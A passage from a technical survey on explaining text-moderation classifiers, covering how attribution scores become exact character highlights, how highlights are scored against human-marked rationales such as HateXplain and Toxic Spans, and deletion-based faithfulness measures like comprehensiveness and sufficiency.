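Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction of the model that assumes influence adds up linearly, and it inherits any errors of the underlying method. None of their tasks involved moderation, where discarding negative scores could matter a lot. If a message ends with "just kidding, love you" and that phrase pushes the verdict towards "safe", CAGE gives it no weight in explaining an "unsafe" verdict, and the user never learns that it counted in their favour.

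## Turning word scores into exact character positions

An attribution method gives each token a score, but someone who asks why a message was flagged needs to see the relevant part of the text. Software has to convert the scores into character positions, and small choices in that conversion can move a highlight or remove it even when the scores stay the same.

### The offset table

The *Tokenizer* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used open-source tools describes four steps for turning raw text into tokens: normalising the text, splitting it into words, cutting the words into tokens, and adding special markers, for example at the start and end. The software can also build an offset table of every token's position in the original text. Positions count from zero, and the end position is the one just after the token's last character, so [4, 9) covers characters 4 to 8.

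Suppose a tokenizer has no single token for "moron" and cuts it in two:

| Token | Offsets |
|---|---|
| start marker | (0, 0) |
| You | [0, 3) |
| idiot | [4, 9) |
| , | [9, 10) |
| you | [11, 14) |
| mor | [15, 18) |
| on | [18, 20) |
| . | [20, 21) |
| end marker | (0, 0) |

The markers don't correspond to any text, and Hugging Face's *Fast tokenizers' special powers* explains that (0, 0) is reserved for them. Attribution methods can give markers high scores, so a highlighting tool has to skip them. A program that joined "moron" to the end marker would produce a span that starts at 15 and ends at 0.

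Some tokenizers include the space before a word in the word's token. The token for "idiot" then covers [3, 9), and the tool has to trim the space to recover [4, 9).

### Text that changes before the classifier reads it

Normalisation can change the number of characters. Hugging Face's *Components* lists the common operations, including lower-casing, removing accents and applying the standard Unicode normalisation forms. One form, NFKC, replaces the single character "…" with three full stops. In "You idiot… you moron." the second insult starts at position 15, but after NFKC it starts at 17. A tool that applies the new offsets to the original message highlights "ron." instead of "moron". Lower-casing usually keeps the length, but the Turkish capital "İ" can become two characters, an "i" and a separate dot.

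Hugging Face's tokenizers track the alignment while they normalise text, so their offsets refer to the text they received. If the service lower-cases or cleans the message before passing it on, its own code has to record those changes so that the offsets can be mapped back to the original message.

Markup causes larger shifts. In the source text "You <b>idiot</b>, you moron." the insults start at 7 and 22, and they return to 4 and 15 once the service strips the tags. W3C, the web standards organisation, recommends in its annotation model that software remove tags and replace character codes such as "&amp;amp;" with the characters they stand for before counting characters.

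Many classifiers also accept only a limited number of tokens, 512 in the case of BERT. If a service cuts a longer message to fit, the words after the cut get no scores, and in the highlighted message they look the same as words that the classifier processed but that had little effect on its decision. Processing the message in pieces avoids this, but the service must add each piece's starting position to the offsets within that piece. Otherwise, the highlight for an insult near the start of the second piece will appear near the start of the message.

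### Counting units

Even with identical text, two programs can count differently. Put the emoji 😊 and a space in front of the toy message:

| Unit | Length of 😊 | "idiot" | "moron" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code points | 1 | [6, 11) | [17, 22) |
| UTF-16 units | 2 | [7, 12) | [18, 23) |
| UTF-8 bytes | 4 | [9, 14) | [20, 25) |

A code point is one numbered entry in the Unicode standard. UTF-16 and UTF-8 store code points in units of 16 bits and 8 bits, respectively. Python 3 counts code points, while JavaScript, Java and .NET count UTF-16 units. If a Python program reports [6, 11) and a JavaScript web page colours those positions, the reader sees " idio" highlighted. In plain English text all the counts agree, so developers may not notice the error until a user types an emoji.

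The fourth common unit is the grapheme, what a reader sees as one character. A thumbs-up with a skin tone is one grapheme but two code points, four UTF-16 units and eight bytes. If that emoji and a space are added to the front of the text, "idiot" starts at 6 in graphemes, 7 in code points, 9 in UTF-16 units and 13 in bytes. According to Microsoft's *Multilingual and emoji support in Language service features*, its text analysis service counts graphemes by default and lets customers request code points or UTF-16 units instead. W3C's model requires code points, so a browser tool that follows it has to convert its UTF-16 positions.

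### Combining, selecting and merging

Readers expect whole words to be highlighted, so a tool has to combine the scores of word pieces. It can use the first piece's score, the highest score, the mean or the sum. In Hugging Face's example of a model that finds names, the name "Hugging Face" scores 0.974 using the first piece, 0.989 using the highest score and 0.980 using the mean. These numbers are close because each piece has its own probability of belonging to a name. The choice of rule matters more for attribution scores, because they are shares of a total.

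*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) adds up token scores for Shapley values and integrated gradients, since both methods divide a fixed total among the tokens. But the sum can still depend on where the tokenizer splits a word. Suppose "moron" is split into "mor" and "on", which affect the toy classifier only when both are present. Shapley's rule then gives "idiot" 0.55 and each half of "moron" 0.15, so "moron" totals 0.30. When each insult was a single feature, both got 0.425. "Moron" now scores lower because it takes effect only once both halves have been added, and by then "idiot" has usually been added already. A tool that highlights words scoring above 0.4 would highlight only "idiot", because the tokenizer had no single token for "moron".

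A tool can avoid this by masking all the pieces of a word together and scoring the word directly. Zafar and colleagues do the same with sentences. When they reran a sampled Shapley method on the same input, direct sentence scores varied less than token scores. Sentence scores computed by summing token scores often varied more.

Next, the tool needs a rule for which scores are high enough to highlight. A fixed cut-off can leave a message with no highlight at all, as happened to the toy message under leave-one-out. Highlighting a fixed number of words avoids this, but the right number differs between messages. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, study a rule that adapts to each text by selecting every token whose score is above the text's average and higher than the scores of both neighbours.

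On the toy message, this rule selects both insults, whether they score 0.05 or 0.425. But because the rule is relative, it will also find peaks in a message where every score is negligible. It can also miss an insult next to a higher-scoring one, since it compares each word with its neighbours. In "You stupid idiot", it would highlight only the higher-scoring of the two insults.

Finally, the tool merges neighbouring selected tokens into one span. In Hugging Face's method, the span runs from the start of the first token to the end of the last, so the span for "Hugging Face" includes the space between the words. Some tools might also bridge short gaps. Six characters separate the insults in the toy message, and bridging them gives [4, 20), "idiot, you moron", which highlights "you" even though it contributed nothing.

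### Disagreement on tokens and on spans

Two attribution methods that select different words in the same phrase may disagree less than their token scores suggest. Kamp and colleagues tested this with six methods and DistilBERT, a small transformer trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the methods' selections first by token and then by syntactic span, a short phrase such as "the ships" or "are unloading". A span counted as selected if a method chose at least one of its tokens.

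Average agreement between two methods was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases, on a scale where 0.5 means no overlap and 1 means identical choices. Both methods chose only about 22% of the tokens that either chose, and about 38% of the phrases. Random choices would have scored 0.54 and 0.57, so the methods did better than chance, and by more on phrases. This comparison slightly favors the methods, because the random baseline used four tokens per text and the adaptive rule usually chose more.

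Some of the disagreement followed a pattern. Kamp and colleagues looked at nearly 2,000 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", that both plain gradients and gradient times input had selected. Plain gradients almost always chose the noun, while gradient times input chose the determiner in about half of those cases. A moderator who saw "the" highlighted would probably learn little, but the whole phrase could still be informative.

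The cut-off also created some apparent agreement. Under the adaptive rule, integrated gradients selected 7.3 tokens per text on average, and it agreed with other methods no better than with a shuffled copy of its own scores. When Kamp and colleagues computed the rule's average from positive scores only, the selection fell to 3.5 tokens, and all six methods agreed with other methods better than with their own shuffled copies.

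Kamp and colleagues suggest that agreement between methods might serve as a cautious proxy for faithfulness, but methods can also agree because they share a design. Comparing phrases can also hide important differences. If one method picks "not" and another picks "idiot" in "not an idiot", a phrase-level comparison could count this as agreement.

### Sentences, or sentences first

A tool can also highlight whole sentences instead of scoring words. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) does this with ProtoSurE, a second, simpler model trained to imitate a language model's classifications. ProtoSurE splits a text at full stops, exclamation marks and question marks, then compares each sentence with a set of learned prototypes. The researchers illustrate each prototype with a typical sentence from the training data. A sentence's contribution to the label is its similarity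 to a prototype multiplied by that prototype's weight. In a hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score.

ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model in 89.6% of cases, averaged over four open models and four datasets. In the rest, it explains a decision that the language model didn't make. Wei and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked sentences and measured how far the language model's confidence fell. The average drop across three models was 0.192 for ProtoSurE and 0.138 for integrated gradients, the best of the older methods. On GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, ProtoSurE still came first, but the drop was only 0.005.

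Sentences are a poor unit for many chat messages. "You idiot, you moron." is one sentence, so the highlight would cover the entire message, [0, 21). A long comment without punctuation has the same problem, and splitting at every full stop breaks up web addresses.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduce MExGen, a method that scores large units first and refines only the important ones, in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. MExGen removes sentences, measures the effect on the model's output and rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. It splits a sentence into phrases or words only if the sentence's score passes a threshold and ranks among the top few. For a text of 40 sentences with 20 words each, removing each word in turn takes 801 model calls. Scoring the sentences takes 41, and scoring the words of the top two adds 40, for a total of 81.

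Like leave-one-out, this shortcut can miss redundant evidence. If two sentences contain equivalent insults, MExGen may never examine the words within either sentence. Two of its three variants reduce this risk by also removing several units at once.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summaries and answers to questions rather than on classifier labels, though the same calculation works for a one-word label. They removed up to 20% of the text in order of importance and measured how quickly the output changed. All three variants beat PartitionSHAP, a Shapley-based method that scores blocks of tokens, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. MExGen also did better than asking a model to rank the parts of its own input. For Granite-3.3 on one set of news articles, MExGen scored 18.9 and the model's own ranking scored 9.5, where higher is better. The gap was much smaller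 for the larger DeepSeek-V3 on another set, at 14.1 against 13.5.

### Finding a quotation in the source

When a language model outputs the offending words itself, the tool has text but no offset table. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three ways to get positions: the model can copy the whole text with tags around the spans, state the character positions, or quote the spans for a program to find. Scores from 0 to 100 measure overlap with the correct characters and labels. When Llama 3.3 70B marked names of people, places and organisations, tagging scored 82.8, quoting 81.7 and stating positions only 27.7. A language model's input doesn't include character numbers, so the model has to estimate them. Inserting position numbers into the text raised the score for stating positions to 70.0.

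Quoting fails when the model changes the text. Semin and colleagues note that models tend to correct typos and capitals as they copy. If a model quotes "You moron" from the toy message, an exact search finds nothing, because the message has "you moron" at [11, 20). Ignoring capitals fixes this, but then a quoted "you" matches at both 0 and 11.

Fuzzy matching accepts a string that differs by a few letters. It can connect the quotation "idiot" to "1diot" in a message written to evade a filter. It can also connect "moron", a quotation the model made up, to "boron" in a chemistry forum, and the highlight then hides the fabrication. A paraphrase such as "insults the reader's intelligence" has no matching string. Software could look for the sentence closest in meaning, but then the search program, rather than the model, would choose the span. Showing the paraphrase without a highlight is more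 honest.

Semin and colleagues' method, LogitMatch, prevents miscopying by allowing the model to generate only text that continues a passage in the source. This guarantees that the quoted words appear in the source, but not that they influenced the verdict. The method requires control over the model's choice of tokens, which many commercial services don't offer. On essays by learners of English, where the model is prone to correcting mistakes as it copies, LogitMatch raised the score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 12.1 to 17.4.

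If a quoted string appears more than once in the input, extra information is needed to identify the right occurrence. Semin and colleagues built a task in which only some occurrences of a pattern were correct, and asked the models to specify which one they meant. Llama's score rose from 48.5 to 86.5. W3C's annotation model instead stores a little of the text before and after each quotation. If several matches remain under that model, software should treat all of them as selected.

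### What to store with a span

The W3C warns that positions are "very brittle" because any edit can shift them, and recommends recording which version of the text they refer to. For someone else to reproduce a highlight, the record must include that exact text, the unit used to count positions and whether the end position is included. It must also include the versions of the tokenizer and classifier, any cleaning or truncation, the scoring method and its baseline, and the rules for combining, selecting and merging scores. If the highlight comes from a model's quotation, the record must also include the model's original wording and the rule used to match it to the source.

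Storing the highlighted string with its offsets makes errors easy to catch, because cutting the text at those offsets should return the same string. If it returns " idio" instead of "idiot", the offsets were probably counted in the wrong units. Flags for personal data are an exception, because storing the string would put a second copy of someone's card number in the log. For text with access restrictions, W3C suggests storing only the positions.

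## Comparing highlights with passages marked by people

Once a highlight has exact positions, a program can compare it with a human rationale. The comparison takes little work, because people mark each text once and researchers can then score any number of highlights against those marks. The result depends on what the annotators had to mark, how much they agreed and how the researchers measure overlap.

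### How people mark their reasons

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) traces the use of human-marked passages to 2007, when Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had annotators mark the text that supported their labels and used those passages to train better sentiment classifiers. Researchers later began using such passages to judge a classifier's explanations.

The instructions given to annotators strongly affect what they mark. Someone who has to justify a label can stop at the first convincing phrase, while someone who has to find all the evidence must read on. If an annotator justifies the label on "You idiot, you moron." by marking only "idiot", a tool that highlights only "moron" gets no credit. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call marks comprehensive if they cover all the supporting evidence, and they collected new comprehensive marks for three of their datasets.

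ERASER puts seven existing datasets, none of them about moderation, into one format. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking facts and answering questions about a passage, and the average text length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens across the datasets. DeYoung and colleagues measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their values run from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia to 0.85 for fact-checking. These values somewhat overstate agreement, because for three datasets the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. The 0.85 is also based on only 24 documents.

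HateXplain, a dataset closer to moderation, contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab that workers labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. Mathew and colleagues tried out 621 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 253. When most of a post's annotators labeled it hateful or offensive, two or three workers marked the words that justified the label, though they weren't always the workers who had chosen it. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post, while the average post in the whole dataset has 23.

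The researchers found the posts by searching for words on lists of abusive terms, so the marked reasons are probably closer to single words than they would be in ordinary traffic. The three content words that annotators marked most often in hateful posts appear in 30% of those posts. The top three for offensive posts appear in 47% of them.

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the Toxic Spans dataset, built for a public contest. It has 10,629 comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. The researchers told annotators that most earlier raters had judged the comment toxic, and asked which parts were responsible. Between two and seven people marked each comment, and a character counts as toxic if most of them marked it. On a sample of 35 comments, agreement between annotators averaged a kappa of 0.61, and on larger samples it stayed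 above 0.55.

An empty answer in this dataset is hard to interpret. Annotators had to leave a comment unmarked both when they thought it wasn't toxic and when they thought all of it was. The majority vote can also produce an empty answer when annotators choose different words. One comment in the test set, "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove", has an empty official answer. Contestants also found comments in which the annotators had marked an insult in one place and missed the same insult in another.

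### Measures of overlap

Precision is the share of the highlighted text that people also marked. Recall is the share of the marked text that the highlight covers. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is the same as twice the overlap divided by the combined length of the highlight and the marks. Token F1 counts tokens and character F1 counts characters.

Suppose people mark both insults in the toy message, at [4, 9) and [15, 20), and a tool highlights "You idiot", at [0, 9). The overlap is the five characters of "idiot". Precision is 5/9, recall is 5/10, and character F1 is 10/19, or about 0.53.

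Intersection over union is the length two spans share divided by the length they cover together. For the highlight "You idiot" and the marked span "idiot", it is 5/9, or 0.56. DeYoung and colleagues count a value above 0.5 as a match, so the highlight matches the first insult. They then calculate F1 from the matches. The tool's only span is a match, so precision is 1. One of the two marked spans is matched, so recall is ½ and span F1 is 0.67.

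But ERASER counts tokens for this test, not characters. "You idiot" and "idiot" share one token out of two, and this overlap of 0.5 fails because a match requires more than 0.5. The highlight's span F1 therefore drops from 0.67 to 0.

| Highlight | Character F1 | Token F1 | Span F1 (in characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "You idiot" | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "idiot, you moron" | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0 |
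| the whole message | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0 |

The token column treats each of the four words as a token and ignores punctuation. Colouring the entire message is uninformative, yet it gets a better character F1 than colouring "You idiot". A tool that joins the two insults into one span gets the best character F1 in the table but fails the span test completely. Reporting only one of these measures can easily mislead readers.

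For attribution scores that have not yet been turned into a highlight, researchers use the area under the precision-recall curve. They gradually lower the cut-off so that more tokens count as highlighted, plot precision against recall, and measure the area under the curve. The result depends only on how the scores rank the tokens. In the toy message, leave-one-out and Shapley's rule both reach the maximum area of 1 as long as the other tokens score lower than the insults, even though the two methods give the insults very different scores.

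Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, prefer Cohen's kappa to F1, because F1 makes no allowance for overlap that arises by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The highlight "You idiot" and the human marks agree on 12 of the 21 characters, with five in both and seven in neither. This is an agreement of 0.57, but two random selections of the same sizes would be expected to reach 0.50, so kappa is only 0.14. If the same insults appeared in a 200-character comment, kappa would rise to 0.50 because the extra unmarked text would count as agreement, while F1 would remain at 0.53. Kappas from short and long texts are therefore hard to compare.

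Texts in which people marked no passages need a special scoring rule. In the Toxic Spans contest, a system scored 1 on such a comment if it highlighted nothing and 0 if it highlighted even one character.

### A word list as competitor

Ninety-one teams submitted valid entries to the contest. Most trained a model directly on the marked spans. A few trained a classifier on whole comments and applied post-hoc methods such as LIME or SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values.

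| System | Character F1, in % |
|---|---|
| Winning team: three BERT-based span models, combined by vote | 70.83 |
| Median team | 67.58 |
| Best word list | 64.98 |
| BERT toxicity classifier with SHAP | 59.87 |
| Logistic regression with LIME | 58.88 |
| Attention weights of an older recurrent network | 50.07 |
| Random characters | 12.22 |

The word list contains words that appear often inside the marked spans of the training data and rarely outside them. It scored within six points of the winner and beat every post-hoc method. The comparison is a little unfair to the post-hoc methods, which had no marked spans to learn from. Still, the word list cannot be explaining a toxicity classifier, because it doesn't use one. It scores well because most of the marked spans are single words such as "stupid" and "idiot". The systems did much worse on comments without a marked span, and Pavlopoulos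 and colleagues consider the problem of finding long, unusual spans far from solved.

On HateXplain, which classifier looked more plausible depended on the measure. Mathew and colleagues report that BERT labeled 69% of posts correctly and a recurrent network with attention labeled 62%. With attention weights as the explanation, BERT had the higher token F1 (0.50 against 0.37) but the lower span F1 (0.13 against 0.17).

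### Whether the marked text is enough for a classifier

Comparing highlights with passages marked by people makes most sense if those passages contain the words a classifier needs. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) checked this on six datasets in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They gave classifiers the full text, then only the marked words, then the text without the marked words. If people and classifiers used the same evidence, a classifier would stay confident when given only the marked words and lose confidence when they were removed.

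When researchers removed the words people had marked, the confidence of RoBERTa, their most accurate model, fell by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. When they kept only the marked words, RoBERTa lost more confidence than simpler, less accurate classifiers did on five of the six datasets. A more accurate classifier may well use more of the text than people think to mark.

One of their examples is a real version of the toy message, a Wikipedia comment with two insults. The annotator marked only the first, although the instructions asked for every personal attack. The classifier remained fully confident when given only the marked words, but removing them lowered its confidence by just 0.001 because the second insult was still there.

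In other cases the classifier was at fault. For the sentences "A man sits on a couch" and "The man is laying down on the couch", annotators marked "sits" and "laying", which are enough to show the contradiction. Given only those two words, the classifier lost nearly all its confidence that there was a contradiction. It had apparently not learned that a person can't sit and lie down at the same time. A mismatch between the annotators' marks and the classifier's behavior therefore isn't enough by itself to determine which is wrong.

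Carton and colleagues measured accuracy as well as confidence, and trained some models on only the words people had marked. The marked words worked well for fact-checking, reading comprehension and long film reviews, but poorly for short film-review snippets and the Wikipedia comments, the dataset most like moderation.

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) report a much larger test, in medicine, in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*. They trained classifiers to identify which of 69 sites a cancer began in. They had 128,649 pathology reports and 99,125 passages that specialists had marked while correcting an automated system. The marked passages averaged about 14 words, or 4% of a report.

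| Training text | Accuracy on full reports |
|---|---|
| Marked passages only | 0.780 |
| Reports without the marked passages | 0.900 |
| Full reports | 0.900 |
| Full reports plus 96,679 marked passages | 0.904 |
| Full reports plus 96,679 further reports | 0.908 |

These figures are for the better of the two models. Removing the experts' evidence from the training reports did not change accuracy, although a measure that gives rare cancers equal weight fell slightly, from 0.597 to 0.579. Pathology reports evidently contain repeated information or other clues that a model can learn from. The low accuracy in the first row is less surprising, since a model trained only on fragments of a dozen words must then classify reports of several hundred.

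Metzner and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants accuracy should pay experts to label more reports. Adding passages marked by specialists to the training data brought a small gain in plausibility, as the model gave more attention to the marked words than a model trained on reports alone. For one of the two attention mechanisms, however, training on extra reports raised this overlap about as much.

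In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) asked whether any property of the marks predicts when they will help. They trained four small transformers on six datasets and measured how much each classifier's confidence changed when it saw only the marked words. They expected marks that suffice on their own to be easy for a model to find and useful in training, but the results supported neither expectation. Models were no better at finding such marks than others. In several comparisons, the classifiers were right more often on texts where the unmarked words contributed most to their confidence.

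Training the models' attention on the passages people had marked raised the average score in six to eight of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The clearest gain was in recognising arguments on topics absent from the training data, where BERT's score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

Kamp and colleagues also tried two ways of combining the annotators' marks in HateXplain: keeping every word that any annotator had marked, and keeping only the words that all of them had marked. The first came closer to preserving the classifier's confidence for all four models. Words on which annotators disagree therefore seem to carry evidence, some of which is lost in the usual majority vote.

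### Training attention to match the marks

A developer can also train a classifier to match the human marks by adding the difference between its attention weights and those marks to the error that training reduces. When Mathew and colleagues did this with HateXplain, the recurrent network's token F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.51, but BERT's fell from 0.50 to 0.41. BERT's accuracy still improved slightly, and it became less prone to mistakes about posts that mention particular communities.

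Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, got much closer to the human marks. BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes its own set of weights. They trained a single head in one layer to match the marks, using

total error = classification error + α × (mean squared gap between attention and marks)

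where α sets how much the match counts. At α = 10, span F1 on HateXplain was 0.54, against 0.22 for the best earlier method, and token F1 was 0.65. When the model highlighted a token, annotators had marked it too in 94% of cases, but it found only 58% of the tokens they had marked. The dataset remains in use: *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) evaluates another recurrent model with attention on the same posts.

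The highlights became more plausible without becoming more faithful. When Eilertsen and colleagues removed the highlighted words, the classifier's confidence fell by 0.42, compared with 0.45 for the attention of an ordinary BERT and 0.50 for LIME applied to the BERT that Mathew and colleagues had trained on human marks. On a Portuguese dataset, the trained attention had a higher token F1 (0.75) than LIME (0.67) or SHAP (0.68) with the same base model. But removing its highlights lowered confidence by only 0.45, compared with 0.91 for LIME and 0.85 for SHAP. The LIME and SHAP figures come from a separately trained classifier, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.

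The effect of α supports the same conclusion. Raising it from 0 to 100 increased span F1 from 0.02 to 0.57, while the classification score barely changed. One head out of 144 can learn to attend to the words people would choose while the rest of the network goes on classifying much as before. The stable classification score doesn't prove that this happened, but nothing in the training procedure prevents it.

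An example from Eilertsen and colleagues suggests that the words annotators mark may not be the most useful ones for a moderator. In the sentence "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants", an ordinary BERT attended most to "you", "go" and "back". The trained model attended to "hate" and "all", which Eilertsen and colleagues count as an improvement because annotators had identified those words as decisive. But both words come from the half of the sentence in which the writer denies hating all immigrants, and a moderator would probably learn more from "Go back to where you came from".

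Eilertsen and colleagues suspect that wrong labels in HateXplain make their model's performance look worse than it is. Leaving out 335 doubtful test posts raised the classification score from 0.68 to 0.80, but span F1 rose only from 0.54 to 0.56. They found the doubtful posts by examining the model's predictions, so leaving them out was bound to raise the classification score somewhat.

### Rationales that language models choose themselves

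Brandl and Eberle asked language models to pick out the words in the input that supported the models' answers. They compared these rationales with the words people had marked and with those highlighted by two post-hoc methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input. They used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral.

The models judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about the climate against excerpts from Wikipedia. In the first two tasks, the researchers asked for a rationale only after a correct answer, so those results don't show how the models justify mistakes. In the climate task, they asked for the rationales before the verdict.

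| Task | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|
| Film reviews in English | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The ranges cover the four models. Agreement was highest where a few typical words identify the answer, such as "hours" for overtime. It was lowest for abuse of vulnerability, which an article can describe in many ways without using a typical word. Moderation would probably show the same difference between insults and, for example, manipulation. The figures for climate claims are low partly because the three annotators had low agreement with one another, with a kappa of only 0.36.

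Brandl and Eberle then masked words and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They left out the climate claims because there was no clear way to apply the gradient-based methods to them. Over the first 5 to 10% of masked tokens, masking the self-chosen rationales reduced the preference at least as much as masking the words people had marked, and more than masking the words selected by either post-hoc method.

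The comparison with the post-hoc methods isn't an even one. A self-chosen rationale is a set of words without an order, so the researchers had to decide which words to mask first. They tested the candidates on the model and always chose the ones that caused the largest drop. They ordered the human-marked words the same way, but used the post-hoc methods' own rankings. When they masked the self-chosen words in random order, the early drop was much smaller. The experiment therefore establishes that the models' chosen sets include influential words, but not that a model can identify which of those words matter most.

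The post-hoc methods also often gave their highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text. In the forced labour articles, they favoured names, dates and source labels like "Reuters", whereas people chose words such as "victims" and "poverty". Brandl and Eberle point out that the model needs these markers for its internal processing. High scores for the markers may accurately describe the computation, but they don't help someone who wants to know which words caused the decision.

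### Agreement and faithfulness

The argument against treating overlap as evidence of faithfulness is that overlap measures use only the highlight and the human marks. Replacing the classifier while keeping the same highlight would leave the score unchanged. In the forum example, a highlight on "idiot" would get a perfect F1 and the faithful highlight on the username would get zero.

ERASER includes cases in which a model classifies text accurately from words that poorly match the passages people marked. Lei and colleagues designed a two-part model in which one part selects words and the other classifies the text from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues trained a version of it on film reviews without showing it any human marks. Its classification F1 was 0.92, so the selected words were enough for the second part to classify the reviews accurately. Measured against the human marks, the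 selected words had a span F1 of 0.01 and a token F1 of 0.32.

The two standards can also rank methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME on all seven datasets. Attention agreed better with the human marks on five, but removing the words ranked highest by LIME lowered the classifier's confidence more than removing those ranked highest by attention on all seven. On two datasets, the effect was tiny for both methods.

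For obvious insults, it is a reasonable first guess that an accurate classifier uses roughly the right evidence, so a faithful highlight should resemble the human one. This assumption is much weaker when texts are redundant or contain side clues, as the pathology reports did. Models trained without the passages that experts considered decisive reached the same accuracy on those reports.

A better reason to care about plausibility is that a moderator who has to find the objectionable part of a long post needs the words people would mark, which is the use Pavlopoulos and colleagues had in mind. Another is that people notice when highlights are more plausible. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) showed crowd workers two copies of a film review, each with three highlighted sentences, and asked which set better supported the classification. The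 workers preferred the sentences from a model trained on human marks in 43% of the reviews, preferred those from ordinary attention in 20%, and rated the two sets as equal in the rest.

Both models had classified all of those reviews correctly. Strout and colleagues also looked at a few reviews that both had got wrong. In these, the model trained on human marks tended to choose sentences supporting the wrong answer, while ordinary attention more often picked sentences supporting the right one. They consider the sample too small for a conclusion. If the pattern holds, training for plausibility would make mistaken flags harder for a moderator to spot.

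Human marks can also help find classifiers that are right, or wrong, for bad reasons. This requires highlights already tested for faithfulness by other means, because otherwise a low overlap may only mean that the highlighting method is poor. If the highlights have passed such a test, a low overlap is a reason to examine the classifier's decision. An auditor of the forum classifier could sort thousands of flagged posts by how little the highlights overlap with words that people would mark, and the posts by grimlock77 would come out near the top. Some of the other posts there would be like the Wikipedia comment, where the classifier found the second insult and the annotator missed it.

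## Testing highlights by deleting or masking text

A deletion test involves the classifier itself, unlike a comparison with human marks. The tester removes or masks the highlighted text, runs the classifier again and records how much the score changes.

DeYoung and colleagues define two measures of this kind in ERASER. With *f* as the classifier's score for the flagged category, they are

comprehensiveness = *f*(full text) − *f*(text without the highlight)

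sufficiency = *f*(full text) − *f*(highlight alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it should lower the score, and low sufficiency, because the highlight alone should keep the score up. Some researchers, including Carton and colleagues, reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which means the sign convention needs checking before comparing published figures.

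In the forum example, the highlight on "idiot" has a comprehensiveness of only 0.93 − 0.91 = 0.02, while the highlight on the username has 0.73. The test finds the fault that a comparison with human marks would have hidden. The message "You idiot, you moron." is harder, because either insult is enough for the flag:

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.85 |
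| "idiot" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "moron" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| both insults | 0.85 | 0 |

An auditor who removes one span at a time sees the score drop by only 0.05 each time and may conclude that neither insult matters. Removing both lowers it by 0.85. The redundancy is visible in the sufficiency column, where "idiot" alone keeps the score at 0.90. It is therefore worth removing spans together as well as separately. For a highlight with three spans, testing every combination takes seven calls to the classifier.

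Longer highlights tend to score better on both measures. Highlighting the whole message gets a perfect score on each, because deleting the highlight leaves nothing and keeping it leaves everything. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the length. They either highlight as many tokens as annotators marked on average in that dataset, or remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. In a 30-token comment, 1% is less than one token, so for chat messages the average depends mostly on the largest cuts.

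These measures are still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports both, removing one to five tokens from short texts and 1% to 5% of the tokens from long ones. It uses log-probabilities, which changes what counts as a large effect. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.90 is about 0.05 on either scale, but a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 is 0.09 in probability and 2.3 in log-probability.

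### Deletion and insertion curves

A tester can remove the tokens one by one, most important first, and plot the classifier's score after each step, rather than fixing the length of the highlight. *RISE* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, proposed this deletion curve together with an insertion curve, which starts without the evidence and restores it in order of importance. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls early and has a small area under it, while the insertion curve rises early and has a large one.

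For the toy message, the deletion curve runs 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and the insertion curve runs 0.10, 0.90, 0.95. The ranking is correct in both cases, but it looks excellent on insertion and poor on deletion, because the score barely drops until the second insult is deleted. Redundant texts will tend to produce this pattern.

Researchers often report the area *over* the deletion curve, known as AOPC, which is the average fall in the score over all *N* steps:

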